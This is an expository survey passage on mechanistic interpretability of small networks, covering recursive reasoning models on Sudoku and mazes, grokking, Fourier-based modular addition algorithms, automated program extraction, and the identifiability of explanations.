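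HRM's loss falls smoothly from pass to pass when averaged over many puzzles. On individual puzzles, Ren and Liu found that the loss usually dropped a little, stayed flat for many passes, and then either went to zero almost at once or never reached it. During the flat stretch, the hidden state stayed near what they call a spurious fixed point, a stable state that represents a wrong answer. To understand why it got stuck, they counted the conflicts in the answers, where a row with two 5s counts as one conflict. In an example they mapped, the wrong answer had few conflicts, and moving from it towards the right one first created more. They did not claim that HRM works by reducing this count.

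Ren and Liu concluded that HRM guesses more than it reasons, and they used this idea to improve it. They added easier puzzles to the training data, relabelled the digits of each test puzzle in several ways, and took a vote over these versions and over ten snapshots from training. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 96.9%. This large gain is weak evidence for guessing, because extra attempts help any solver whose mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. The sudden jumps are better evidence. They also cast doubt on the account by Rodrigues and Kang, who describe HRM as gradually refining its solution. Their main curves are averages, and an average over many sudden jumps at different times also looks gradual.

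Voting and puzzle identifiers also account for much of TRM's success on ARC-AGI-1. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) studied the trained copy that ARC Prize uses for verification. It scored 40% when it voted across 1,000 variants of each puzzle and 29.25% when it answered once. With voting, it reached 38.25% after the first of its four recursion steps, about two points below its final score. As in ARC Prize's tests of HRM, repeating the recursion step added little when the trained model was used.

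When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced each puzzle's identifier with a blank or random one, the score fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that the identifier works like a key that retrieves a stored procedure, but they call this a hypothesis because they did not examine the network's internal values. The drop is unsurprising, since the identifier is the network's only information about which change to make. It shows that this trained network needs identifiers, but another network might not. HRM's designers told ARC Prize that earlier versions worked well on larger datasets of the same kind when they received the example pairs directly.

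The importance of stopping early also seems to depend on the experiment. HRM learns when to stop, but its published code runs every pass during testing. Ge and colleagues used the learned stopping rule in testing instead, and report that accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55% to above 90%. ARC Prize had found that the loop matters more in training than in use, but it tested different puzzles, so both findings could be right. Ge and colleagues attribute their gain to avoiding extra passes that spoil correct answers. Ren and Liu saw such spoiling on easy Sudokus but not on the hard ones in the test set, so the explanation is doubtful even if the gain is real.

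### One state is enough

The evidence so far left a puzzle about the two hidden states. HRM's hierarchy made little difference, but TRM lost 15.5 points when it had only one state. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to do without the second state. Their network, STRM, has a single state s and a single update:

s ← (1 − a) × s + a × f(s + x)

This mixes the network's latest output into the old state. (The network also rescales s before using it, which the formula leaves out.) The rate a varies across the numbers in the state, from 1 for the fastest to 1/49 for the slowest. If the fastest and slowest numbers both start at 0 and the network outputs 49 for both on every call, the fastest reaches 49 on the first call, while the slowest reaches 1 on the first call and about 2 on the second. STRM reads its answer only from the slower half of the state,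 so a result has to persist over several calls before it affects the answer much.

With the same number of parameters and calls as TRM, STRM solved 91.2% of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, averaged over two seeds. Without the slow averaging, it solved 55.0%, although it solved 99.3% of the training puzzles. When every number in the state had the same rate, 1/7, it solved 81.9%.

These results change what the earlier ablation seems to show. In TRM, the answer state y changes only once for every six updates of z, and the network reads its answer from y alone. Removing y therefore removed both a separate place for the answer and a slow route from the computation to the output, so the drop to 71.9% could not show which of them mattered. Glass and colleagues restored the slow route without the second state, and the network did better than TRM. Their single-rate version has neither a second state nor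 a division into fast and slow parts, yet it keeps about three quarters of the gain from averaging.

The training scores also count against Jolicoeur-Martineau's explanation. If a single state left too little room for both the answer and the reasoning, the network should have struggled with the training puzzles too. Instead, it solved almost all of them but failed on new ones, which is overfitting. Glass and colleagues therefore treat TRM's second state as a form of regularization. This fits Jolicoeur-Martineau's suspicion about why the loop helps, but it doesn't yet explain why slow changes favour solutions that generalize.

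Her explanation could still be partly right. Glass and colleagues think the fast numbers in their state serve as working memory and the slow ones gather the answer, which would reproduce her division inside one state. But they compared only accuracies and didn't examine what either group of numbers holds.

Their comparison with TRM was also more careful than most, because they searched for good training settings for both designs and let the learning rate differ between them. But the size of STRM's advantage depends on which weights are compared. It is 3.8 points with each network's best weights and 13.9 points with the final weights, because TRM gets worse late in training. TRM's final accuracy was 70.0% with one seed and 84.6% with the other. That 14.6-point difference is nearly as large as the 15.5 points that TRM lost with a single state, and Jolicoeur-Martineau's tables give only one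 figure for each version.

Glass and colleagues also found an error in the maze training data. TRM's code makes extra training examples by rotating or flipping a maze together with its shortest path. A maze can have several equally short paths, but the test accepts only the one that a tie-breaking rule selects, and a flipped path often breaks that rule. In their experiments, TRM solved 84.6% of the mazes without the extra examples and only 11.7% with them. After they corrected the examples, it reached 94.5% at its best, about the same as STRM. TRM's published accuracy was 85.3%, so better data and training settings added nearly as much as TRM's published advantage over HRM on this task.

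### Silencing parts of a trained network

Interactions also complicate silencing units inside a single network. Suppose a network answers "yes" when the sum of two hidden units exceeds 0.5, and both units equal 1 whenever "yes" is correct. If a researcher silences either one, the sum falls from 2 to 1 and the network still answers "yes". Testing one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters, but silencing both would prevent the network from ever answering "yes".

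*Not playing around*, an essay in The Transmitter on small models in neuroscience, describes a network with only one hidden neuron. Silencing one neuron or one connection at a time gave an inaccurate picture of how even this network worked. The researchers proposed silencing different combinations of elements instead, and later applied their method to a model with 56 billion parameters. Trying every combination is rarely possible, because even sixty hidden units have more than a billion billion combinations.

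Rodrigues and Kang found similar effects when they silenced HRM's two states. On Sudoku, setting the low-level state to zero at any one step did little, but doing so at every step lowered accuracy about as much as silencing the high-level state at every step. The network can probably rebuild the low-level state from the puzzle and the high-level state, unless the low-level state is silenced every time. The effects of silencing the high-level state aren't additive either. Silencing it at every step lowered accuracy on individual cells by 19.3 points, while silencing it only at the last step lowered it by 26.0.

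On mazes, two kinds of intervention gave different pictures of which state matters more. Setting the high-level state to zeros at every step, which removes its information, reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the low-level state, so the high-level state looks more important. Rodrigues and Kang then gave the network wrong information by replacing one state with the corresponding state from a different maze. From the fourth step on, replacing the low-level state ruined about half of the valid paths, while replacing the high-level state did little damage until the end. They infer that the low-level state carries the developing path and that the high-level state matters most when the network produces its output. On Sudoku, by contrast, they found the developing solution in the high-level state, so the labels "planning" and "detailed computation" don't fit both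 tasks.

Rodrigues and Kang also trained simple classifiers to read facts about a puzzle from HRM's hidden states, such as whether a Sudoku cell was correct. By the last step, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time. But removing the directions in the hidden states that the classifiers relied on hurt HRM's performance no more than removing random directions. HRM therefore did not seem to depend on these facts in the form that the classifiers had found.

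## Explaining success by finding the algorithm

The ablations of HRM and TRM showed which parts matter, but not how the networks solve a Sudoku. Researchers have got further with modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. They have written a trained network's method as a formula and tested it against the weights. This work began with a puzzle about when such networks start to succeed.

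### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete tables. Each table listed the results of an operation on two inputs, such as addition or division modulo 97, where 97 wraps around to 0. An arbitrary symbol stood for each number, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest.

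In their most striking run, Power and colleagues trained a network with about 400,000 parameters on half of the table for division modulo 97. It was close to perfect on that half within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it hardly improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to become almost perfect. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorize. The researchers called this delayed success grokking.

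The delay depended on the amount of data. One table listed the results of combining two reorderings of five items. When the networks trained on 25% to 30% of this table, they took 40% to 50% longer to generalize if another 1% of the data was removed. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data they needed compared with most other techniques. On some tables, such as the one for x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorized, even when they trained on 95% of the entries.

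Power and colleagues could describe these conditions, but not the method a network had learned by the end of training. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle, but they did not explain how the network used the circle to add.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the method a one-layer transformer had learned for adding modulo 113. They trained the transformer, which had 512 hidden units, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, and after about 10,000 passes through them it got nearly all the others right too.

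The method turns each number into an angle. On a clock with p hours, the number a sits at the angle 2πa/p, and adding b means turning by another 2πb/p. A full turn leads back to the start, so the sum wraps around without any extra step. The network uses several such circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at k times its usual angle. Writing w for 2πk/p, the steps are:

1. The first weights turn each number into a position on the circle, which is cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a, and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for b.
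2. The attention step and the hidden units combine the two positions into the position of the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. The output weights compare this position with that of every possible answer c:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
4. The network adds up the results for all its frequencies, so the logit for c is roughly proportional to the sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

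For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or p, and every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines are smaller and partly cancel out. Suppose that p is 7 and the network has to add 5 and 4. The sum is 9, which wraps around to 2. With the frequencies 1 and 2, the possible answers score as follows:

| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
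| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Adding a second frequency raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60, because the numbers next to 2 on one circle are further from it on the other. Extra circles matter more when there are more numbers. With 113 numbers and a single circle, the lead would be only about 0.0015, so a tiny error could reverse it.

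### Evidence for the formula

To look for circles, Nanda and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves and measures the strength of each. A list of 113 numbers can contain waves of 56 frequencies. Only six were strong in the weights that encode the inputs, and the rest of the network used five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

This pattern could still have been a by-product, like the transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip that followed a pixel's brightness without setting it. So Nanda and colleagues checked what the network did with the waves. The output weights responded to just ten combinations of hidden units, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The cosines and sines of w(a + b) that the formula predicts accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in these combinations. The sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million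 logits. Replacing the network's own logits with this sum reduced the loss on new pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

They also found that deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much higher, while deleting everything except the five reduced it by 70%. When they removed the ten combinations from the hidden units' values, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. Unlike the directions that Rodrigues and Kang's classifiers found in HRM, this structure is one the network depends on.

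The evidence is weakest for the step that combines the two positions. A wave formula with a single frequency accounted for at least 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 hidden units, and replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. These results show roughly what the units compute, but not how ReLU, whose graph is two straight lines, produces products of waves.

### What happened during the delay

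Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in copies of the network saved during training. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before a sudden jump in performance:

- restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits;
- excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the five frequencies are missing.

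A memorized table should be spread over all the frequencies, so deleting five of them should barely affect it. If the network relies on rotation, the same deletion should ruin its answers. The two measures divide the training run into three phases.

In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training pairs. Excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network's answers did not yet depend on the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although accuracy on new pairs barely changed. The network was building up the rotation method while it still held the memorized answers. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the total size of the weights dropped sharply, the memorized answers faded, and the network began to get new pairs right.

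Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which in their setup shrank every weight by 0.1% at each step. Once a network fits its training data, the loss has little effect on the weights, so weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights, in this case rotation. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on related tasks, noise from the memorized answers had been spoiling the results of the rotation method. That explains why accuracy jumped late even though the method had developed gradually.

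Researchers need to know the final frequencies to calculate the measures, so they can only use them to reconstruct a run afterwards. Nanda and colleagues say that they can't predict when the jump will come. The measures also don't carry over directly to other operations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that progress on addition appears as a shrinking number of frequencies, while progress on multiplication appears as a shift towards either cosines or sines.

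Weight decay also doesn't fully explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other form of regularization, but Power and colleagues had turned it off in their run of a million steps. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) gave a more general account based on the overall size of the weights. As the weights get larger, training loss typically falls and stays low, while test loss falls and then rises again. A network can therefore fit its training data with weights that are too large to generalize, and it will generalize only after they shrink. With this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images and language and eliminated it on tables like those of Power and colleagues. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reported grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden units. So the circles explain what this network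 learned during the delay, but the delay can occur without circles or a neural network.

Neither account explains why training finds waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains this for simple networks without attention by what it calls a lottery ticket mechanism. The name comes from an older hypothesis that a network's random start contains a few parts that happen to suit the task, like winning tickets, and that training strengthens them.

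### The Clock and the Pizza

Multiplication is the difficult part of the rotation method. A weighted sum can't multiply one input by another, but attention can, because it multiplies the information from each position by a share that depends on the inputs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one in which every position always received the same share, so that the attention step could add the information from the two numbers but not multiply it. Both networks learned to add modulo 59 perfectly and placed the numbers on circles. The paper concluded that the ordinary network used the rotation method, which it called the Clock, and that the other used a method it called the Pizza.

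The Pizza starts from the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The expression in the second pair of brackets gives a direction that depends only on the sum. The factor in front depends only on the difference and sets how far the midpoint is from the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 4, 2 + 3 and 12 + 5 all come to 5, and the midpoints of these pairs lie on one line through the centre. The midpoint for 11 + 6, which also comes to 5, is on the same line but across the centre from the others. The lines for different sums divide the face into slices. To add two numbers, the network has to find the slice that contains their midpoint.

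It also has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values make this possible, and ReLU can produce them, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. If t is half the angle of the sum, the result is close to the cosine of the whole angle. The score for an answer c then comes to about

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers. In the example with seven numbers and frequencies 1 and 2, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 2 for both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3. The Pizza gives it 0.90 + 0.62 = 1.52 for 5 + 4, but 0.22 + 0.90 = 1.12 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the first circle. Numbers exactly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, have their midpoint at the centre, which belongs to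 no slice. A Pizza therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one are closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two metrics:

- Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the first number's position and in the second's. It is near 100% if the responses match. The network with fixed attention scored 99.4% and the ordinary one 33.4%.
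- Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the right answer's logit among pairs with the same difference, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is low if the difference largely determines the logit. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

The high symmetricity is to be expected, since a network that adds the two positions treats them alike. Stronger evidence came from keeping only one circle in the fixed-attention network. The Pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula for 75%.

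Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions to find out what determines which algorithm a network learns. As the proportion of ordinary attention rose, networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because extra width helps the other layers more than it helps attention, which still uses a single share for each position.

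These results cover only the networks that arranged the numbers in almost perfect circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve. Zhong and colleagues left those for later study, so nobody had explained how most of the networks did addition.

### One algorithm or several

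The universality hypothesis predicts that different networks trained on similar tasks will learn similar mechanisms. The Pizza looked like a counterexample, but McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza both implement the same, more abstract algorithm.

They based it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that a few remainders can be enough to identify a number. Suppose a number is from 0 to 90. If it leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 after division by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number in that range is in both lists.

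The theorem needs a modulus with suitable factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13, but 59 and 113 are prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency picks out a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. In the table for 5 + 4, for example, only the answers 1, 2 and 3 have positive scores when k = 1, and only 2, 5 and 6 do when k = 2. The right answer, 2, is the only number in both groups.

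This description leads to a testable prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random for a modulus of n, then with probability ρ the right answer leads every other by more than a share δ of its own score, as long as

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For a modulus of 113, a probability of 95% and a lead of one tenth, six frequencies are enough. Nanda and colleagues' network used five. Because the formula contains the logarithm of n, much larger tables should need only a few more frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention. They also trained networks on a modulus of 66, which, unlike 113, is not prime. These networks tended to use frequencies that divide 66, for which the groups are exact, as in the original theorem.

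The prediction doesn't hold for networks with one hidden layer and no trained positions for the numbers, which use every possible frequency. Adding either a second layer or trained positions reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues found how to cause this reduction but say they don't know why it happens.

Their algorithm is also general enough that Zhong and colleagues' distinction between the Clock and the Pizza still holds. Two programs can both search a map by looking at all the nearest places first but store the list of places differently. Similarly, a Clock and a Pizza could both use groups of numbers to narrow down the answer and still differ in every intermediate step.

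In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argued that the intermediate steps are the same too. The combined positions that reach a network's hidden units should lie on the rim of a circle if the network follows the Clock, and fill a disc if it follows the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one frequency in each of two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, a Clock and a Pizza, and found that the positions formed a disc in both.

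They then trained hundreds of networks of their own and recorded which pair of numbers activated each hidden unit most strongly. The results for ordinary and fixed attention were almost identical, and in both cases the two numbers were usually close together. The only design that differed was a network without attention that receives the two positions side by side instead of added together. Its hidden units kept the two angles separate, so the positions formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues showed that the disc is a flattened version of this torus, and suggest that networks always learn either the full torus or a flattened version.

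If these seven researchers are right, Nanda and colleagues' account needs a correction in the step where its evidence was weakest. The circles at the start and the cosines at the end remain, but the hidden units work from something like a midpoint instead of a completed rotation. This is not settled, and because five of the seven also wrote the paper on the Chinese remainder theorem, their results are not an independent check on that paper. Even if the two original networks share a disc, they are not identical, since the right answer's logit depended heavily on the difference between the inputs in one and only slightly in the other.

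Outside these designs, the evidence for universality is mixed. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that recurrent networks trained on modular addition also rely on a few frequencies. *A Toy Model of Universality* had proposed a generalization of rotation that would also cover tasks such as combining reorderings. McCracken and colleagues point out that Dashiell Stander and others later found that networks trained on reorderings sorted them into groups instead. Power and colleagues' plots had shown such groups in 2022. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate groups will appear in every task of this family, but they have not tested the tasks between the two extremes of modular addition and combining reorderings.

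### Extracting programs automatically

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one network on one task. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate the whole process for recurrent networks. Their system, MIPS, trains a network on examples of a task and then converts the trained network into a short Python program.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can do the task perfectly, training five seeds at each size. Its weights usually look random, partly because many sets of weights do the same thing. One layer can rotate or stretch the hidden state if the next layer undoes the change. MIPS therefore rewrites the weights in a standard form and rounds those very close to whole numbers. A similar step, replacing h and k with h − k, made it clear how the ten-weight network picks the second-largest number.

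MIPS then runs the network on many inputs and looks for clusters in its hidden states. When a network added two binary numbers digit by digit, its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of output digit and carry. In other tasks, the clusters stood for whole numbers, and the gaps between them were multiples of a fixed distance. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the states as 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once the states are labeled, MIPS lists how each one follows from the last and searches for the simplest formula that fits.

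MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The success rate of about half applies only to favourable cases, because Michaud and colleagues chose tasks that they thought a recurrent network could learn and discarded any that their networks didn't master. The method will also be hard to extend to larger hidden states, because MIPS labels clusters as combinations of binary digits by trying every possible assignment. The number of assignments rises from 24 for two digits to about 21 trillion for four.

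RASP is a programming language whose operations match the steps a transformer can take. One operation selects, for each position in a sequence, the positions that meet a condition. Another combines information from the selected positions, and a third applies a function at each position separately. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains, programmers can translate a RASP program into a transformer's weights, or restrict training to weights that correspond to a program. Both approaches produce networks that people can interpret, but neither helps them interpret a network trained in the usual way.

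Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, found a way to recover the algorithms that small transformers use. They first rewrite the network as a program in their own version of RASP. The program is faithful but can be enormous, because it lists every route that information can take through the layers. A one-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a text became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network for the same task became one of 16,201,616 lines. They then delete every part whose removal makes almost no difference to the output, and replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple rules where possible. Both programs shrank to three lines, which calculate each character's share of the text and use the shares as logits. For "banana", the shares are a half for "a", a third for "n" and a sixth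 for "b", so the answer is "a".

Another network learned to copy strings in which no letter appears twice. Its program labels each position with the letter before it, then finds the position labelled with the letter it has just written. If the string is "dacb" and the network has written "da", it finds the position labelled "a", which holds "c", and writes "c". For a harder copying task, Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs from two networks, so the diversity Zhong and colleagues reported isn't limited to arithmetic.

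Huang and colleagues trained their networks on short inputs and tested them on inputs up to three times as long. Their method found programs for all eight of the standard algorithmic tasks on which networks generalized to longer inputs, and for 9 of 14 sets of strings defined by formal rules. It found none for the six tasks on which networks failed to generalize. They take this as the most direct evidence so far that networks generalize to longer inputs because they have learned short programs. The pattern supports that view, but it is a correlation across fairly few tasks.

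Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as a success if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of test inputs. A successful program can therefore leave up to a tenth of the network's behaviour unexplained. They don't blame the method for failing on networks that didn't generalize, because they think those networks contain no short program to find. They may be right, but the method also failed on five sets of strings where the networks did generalize. One possible reason is that the method has to replace a rescaling step inside the transformer with a simpler one, which stops some networks from working. A failed extraction is therefore only weak evidence that a network has no short program.

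## When several explanations fit the same network

Researchers usually accept an account of a network because it predicts the network's outputs and passes tests on the network's internal values. A different account might pass the same tests. For example, Huang and colleagues extracted programs from their networks, but other programs might have matched those networks equally well.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if data can, in principle, single out its value. Two numbers that affect an outcome only through their sum are not identifiable, because no amount of data about the outcome will reveal either one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extended the term to explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. An explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only valid one under fixed standards.

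Whether several explanations fit one network is a separate question from whether two networks learn the same method. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that track whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far. All of them are always right, but the smallest group of hidden units that carries the answer has two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Although these networks differ, each could have only one correct explanation. The later dispute about whether Zhong and colleagues' Clock network follows the Clock is about identifiability, because it concerns a single network.

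The worry about identifiability can be put as an argument:

1. Researchers accept an explanation of a network if it passes certain tests.
2. Several incompatible explanations of the same network can pass those tests.
3. Incompatible explanations can't all be true.
4. Therefore, passing the tests doesn't show that an explanation is true.

How strong this is depends on which tests researchers use, how often rival explanations pass them, and whether the rivals really conflict.

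### Two readings of a tiny network

XOR is the function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network with two hidden units, p and q, can compute it for inputs a and b:

p = ReLU(a + b)
q = ReLU(a + b − 0.5)
output = 3p − 4q

| Inputs | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Someone could read p as OR, counting it as "on" above 0, and q as AND, counting it as "on" above 1. The network then computes "OR but not AND", which is XOR. They could also read q as OR, "on" above 0, and p as AND, "on" above 1, and again get XOR. Both readings fit every number in the table.

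To choose between the explanations, a researcher can run the network on two 0s but give p the value it has for two 1s. The output becomes 3 × 2 − 4 × 0 = 6, which counts as a 1 because it is above 0.5. This is the expected result if p is OR, because the swap turns OR on and leaves AND off. If p were AND, the output should be 0. Treating p as OR also correctly predicts the output for every other such swap.

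Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The test distinguishes between the explanations in this example, but it doesn't always do so in trained networks.

### Counting the explanations

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. It has only 18 connections, so they could examine every part of it. They looked for explanations in the two ways common in the field.

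One way to explain a network is to start with a circuit, a part of the network that connects inputs to an output. In one study, researchers ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

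The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for groups of units that respond to interchange interventions the way the algorithm's steps should. A network of this depth could follow 56 different formulas for XOR, by the paper's count. Tests of two of these formulas found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

The larger total overstates the problem, because two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a connection that does nothing. Two quite separate circuits can also both be at work in the full network, each able to do the task alone, so the two explanations don't conflict. The matches for two formulas are harder to dismiss, because people who ask how a network computes XOR want to know which formula it uses.

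As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. The circuit figures are lower limits, because the search skipped circuits that included most of the network. Among the networks for which they found any explanation, none had exactly one reading of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm.

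Harder training tasks somewhat reduced the number of explanations. When a network had to compute several logic gates at once, this number fell as gates were added, up to four, and did not clearly change after that. Noise in the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of interpretations.

Harder tasks should leave fewer explanations. XOR has only four inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, whereas Nanda and colleagues' formula for modular addition had to fit 1.4 million logits. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. But those layers had three units each and gave one yes-or-no answer, so they were much like the XOR networks. How fast the number of explanations falls on richer tasks is still unknown.

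### Matching an algorithm to any network

An interchange intervention requires a map that pairs each step of the algorithm with something in the network. Causal abstraction is the general theory of such maps. Under this theory, an algorithm describes a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network.

In the XOR example, the map paired each step with one unit. A linear map can pair a step with a weighted combination of units, such as h − k in the ten-weight network that picks the second-largest number. The theory also allows non-linear maps, which can transform the hidden values in any reversible way.

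Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that does the task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- each layer keeps all the information about the input;
- each layer has some hidden values that would produce any given output;
- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

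Roughly, the hidden values identify the input, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do next and produce hidden values that lead to that answer. The map itself is then carrying out the algorithm, so we learn nothing about the network from the match.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. In one task, a network receives two pairs of number lists and should answer yes if the lists match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the expected algorithm fitted the early layers of a small trained network much better than the last layer. With non-linear maps, it fitted all the layers almost perfectly, and it scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

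The same happened with language models. Given "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", a model should predict "Juana". An algorithm can do this by checking the order of the names. With non-linear maps, this algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The theorem covers only networks that succeed at their task, so the experiments go further than the proof. They show that if the map is flexible enough, even a perfect match can be worthless as evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

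A map scored badly when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with names it had not seen in training. Every kind of map also scored near 50% on one algorithm for the number lists, which copies the first list and does everything else in a single step. The researchers think their maps were too small for this algorithm.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem and gives results that look more sensible. In the largest language model, the score with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. But this restriction assumes that the network stores the relevant facts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has found a large pretrained language model that violates this assumption in a way that affects its output. It also cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols and do violate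 the assumption. Researchers studying small networks could therefore miss the right explanation if they use only linear maps, but unrestricted maps could let them find whichever explanation they were looking for.

### Two accounts of how networks combine reorderings

Researchers have given two different explanations of networks that learn Power and colleagues' table of reorderings. Each entry in the table is the result of applying one reordering of five items and then a second. There are 120 reorderings, which make 14,400 pairs, and in the usual setup, which *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) describes, the network trains on 40% of those pairs. The test pairs are new combinations of reorderings the network saw in training, so it has to learn how reorderings combine.

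*A Toy Model of Universality* (Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda) explained these networks with representations. A representation turns each reordering into a table of numbers, so that multiplying two tables gives the table for the combined reordering. The simplest has one number per table, which is 1 if the reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number.

To picture a larger representation, imagine four items as the corners of a tetrahedron. Every reordering of the items is a rotation or reflection of the solid, which a 3-by-3 table can describe. Five items need a similar solid in four dimensions and 4-by-4 tables. According to Chughtai and his colleagues, the network looks up the tables for its two inputs, multiplies them in its hidden units, and compares the product with the table for each possible answer. The rotation method for modular addition is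 a special case.

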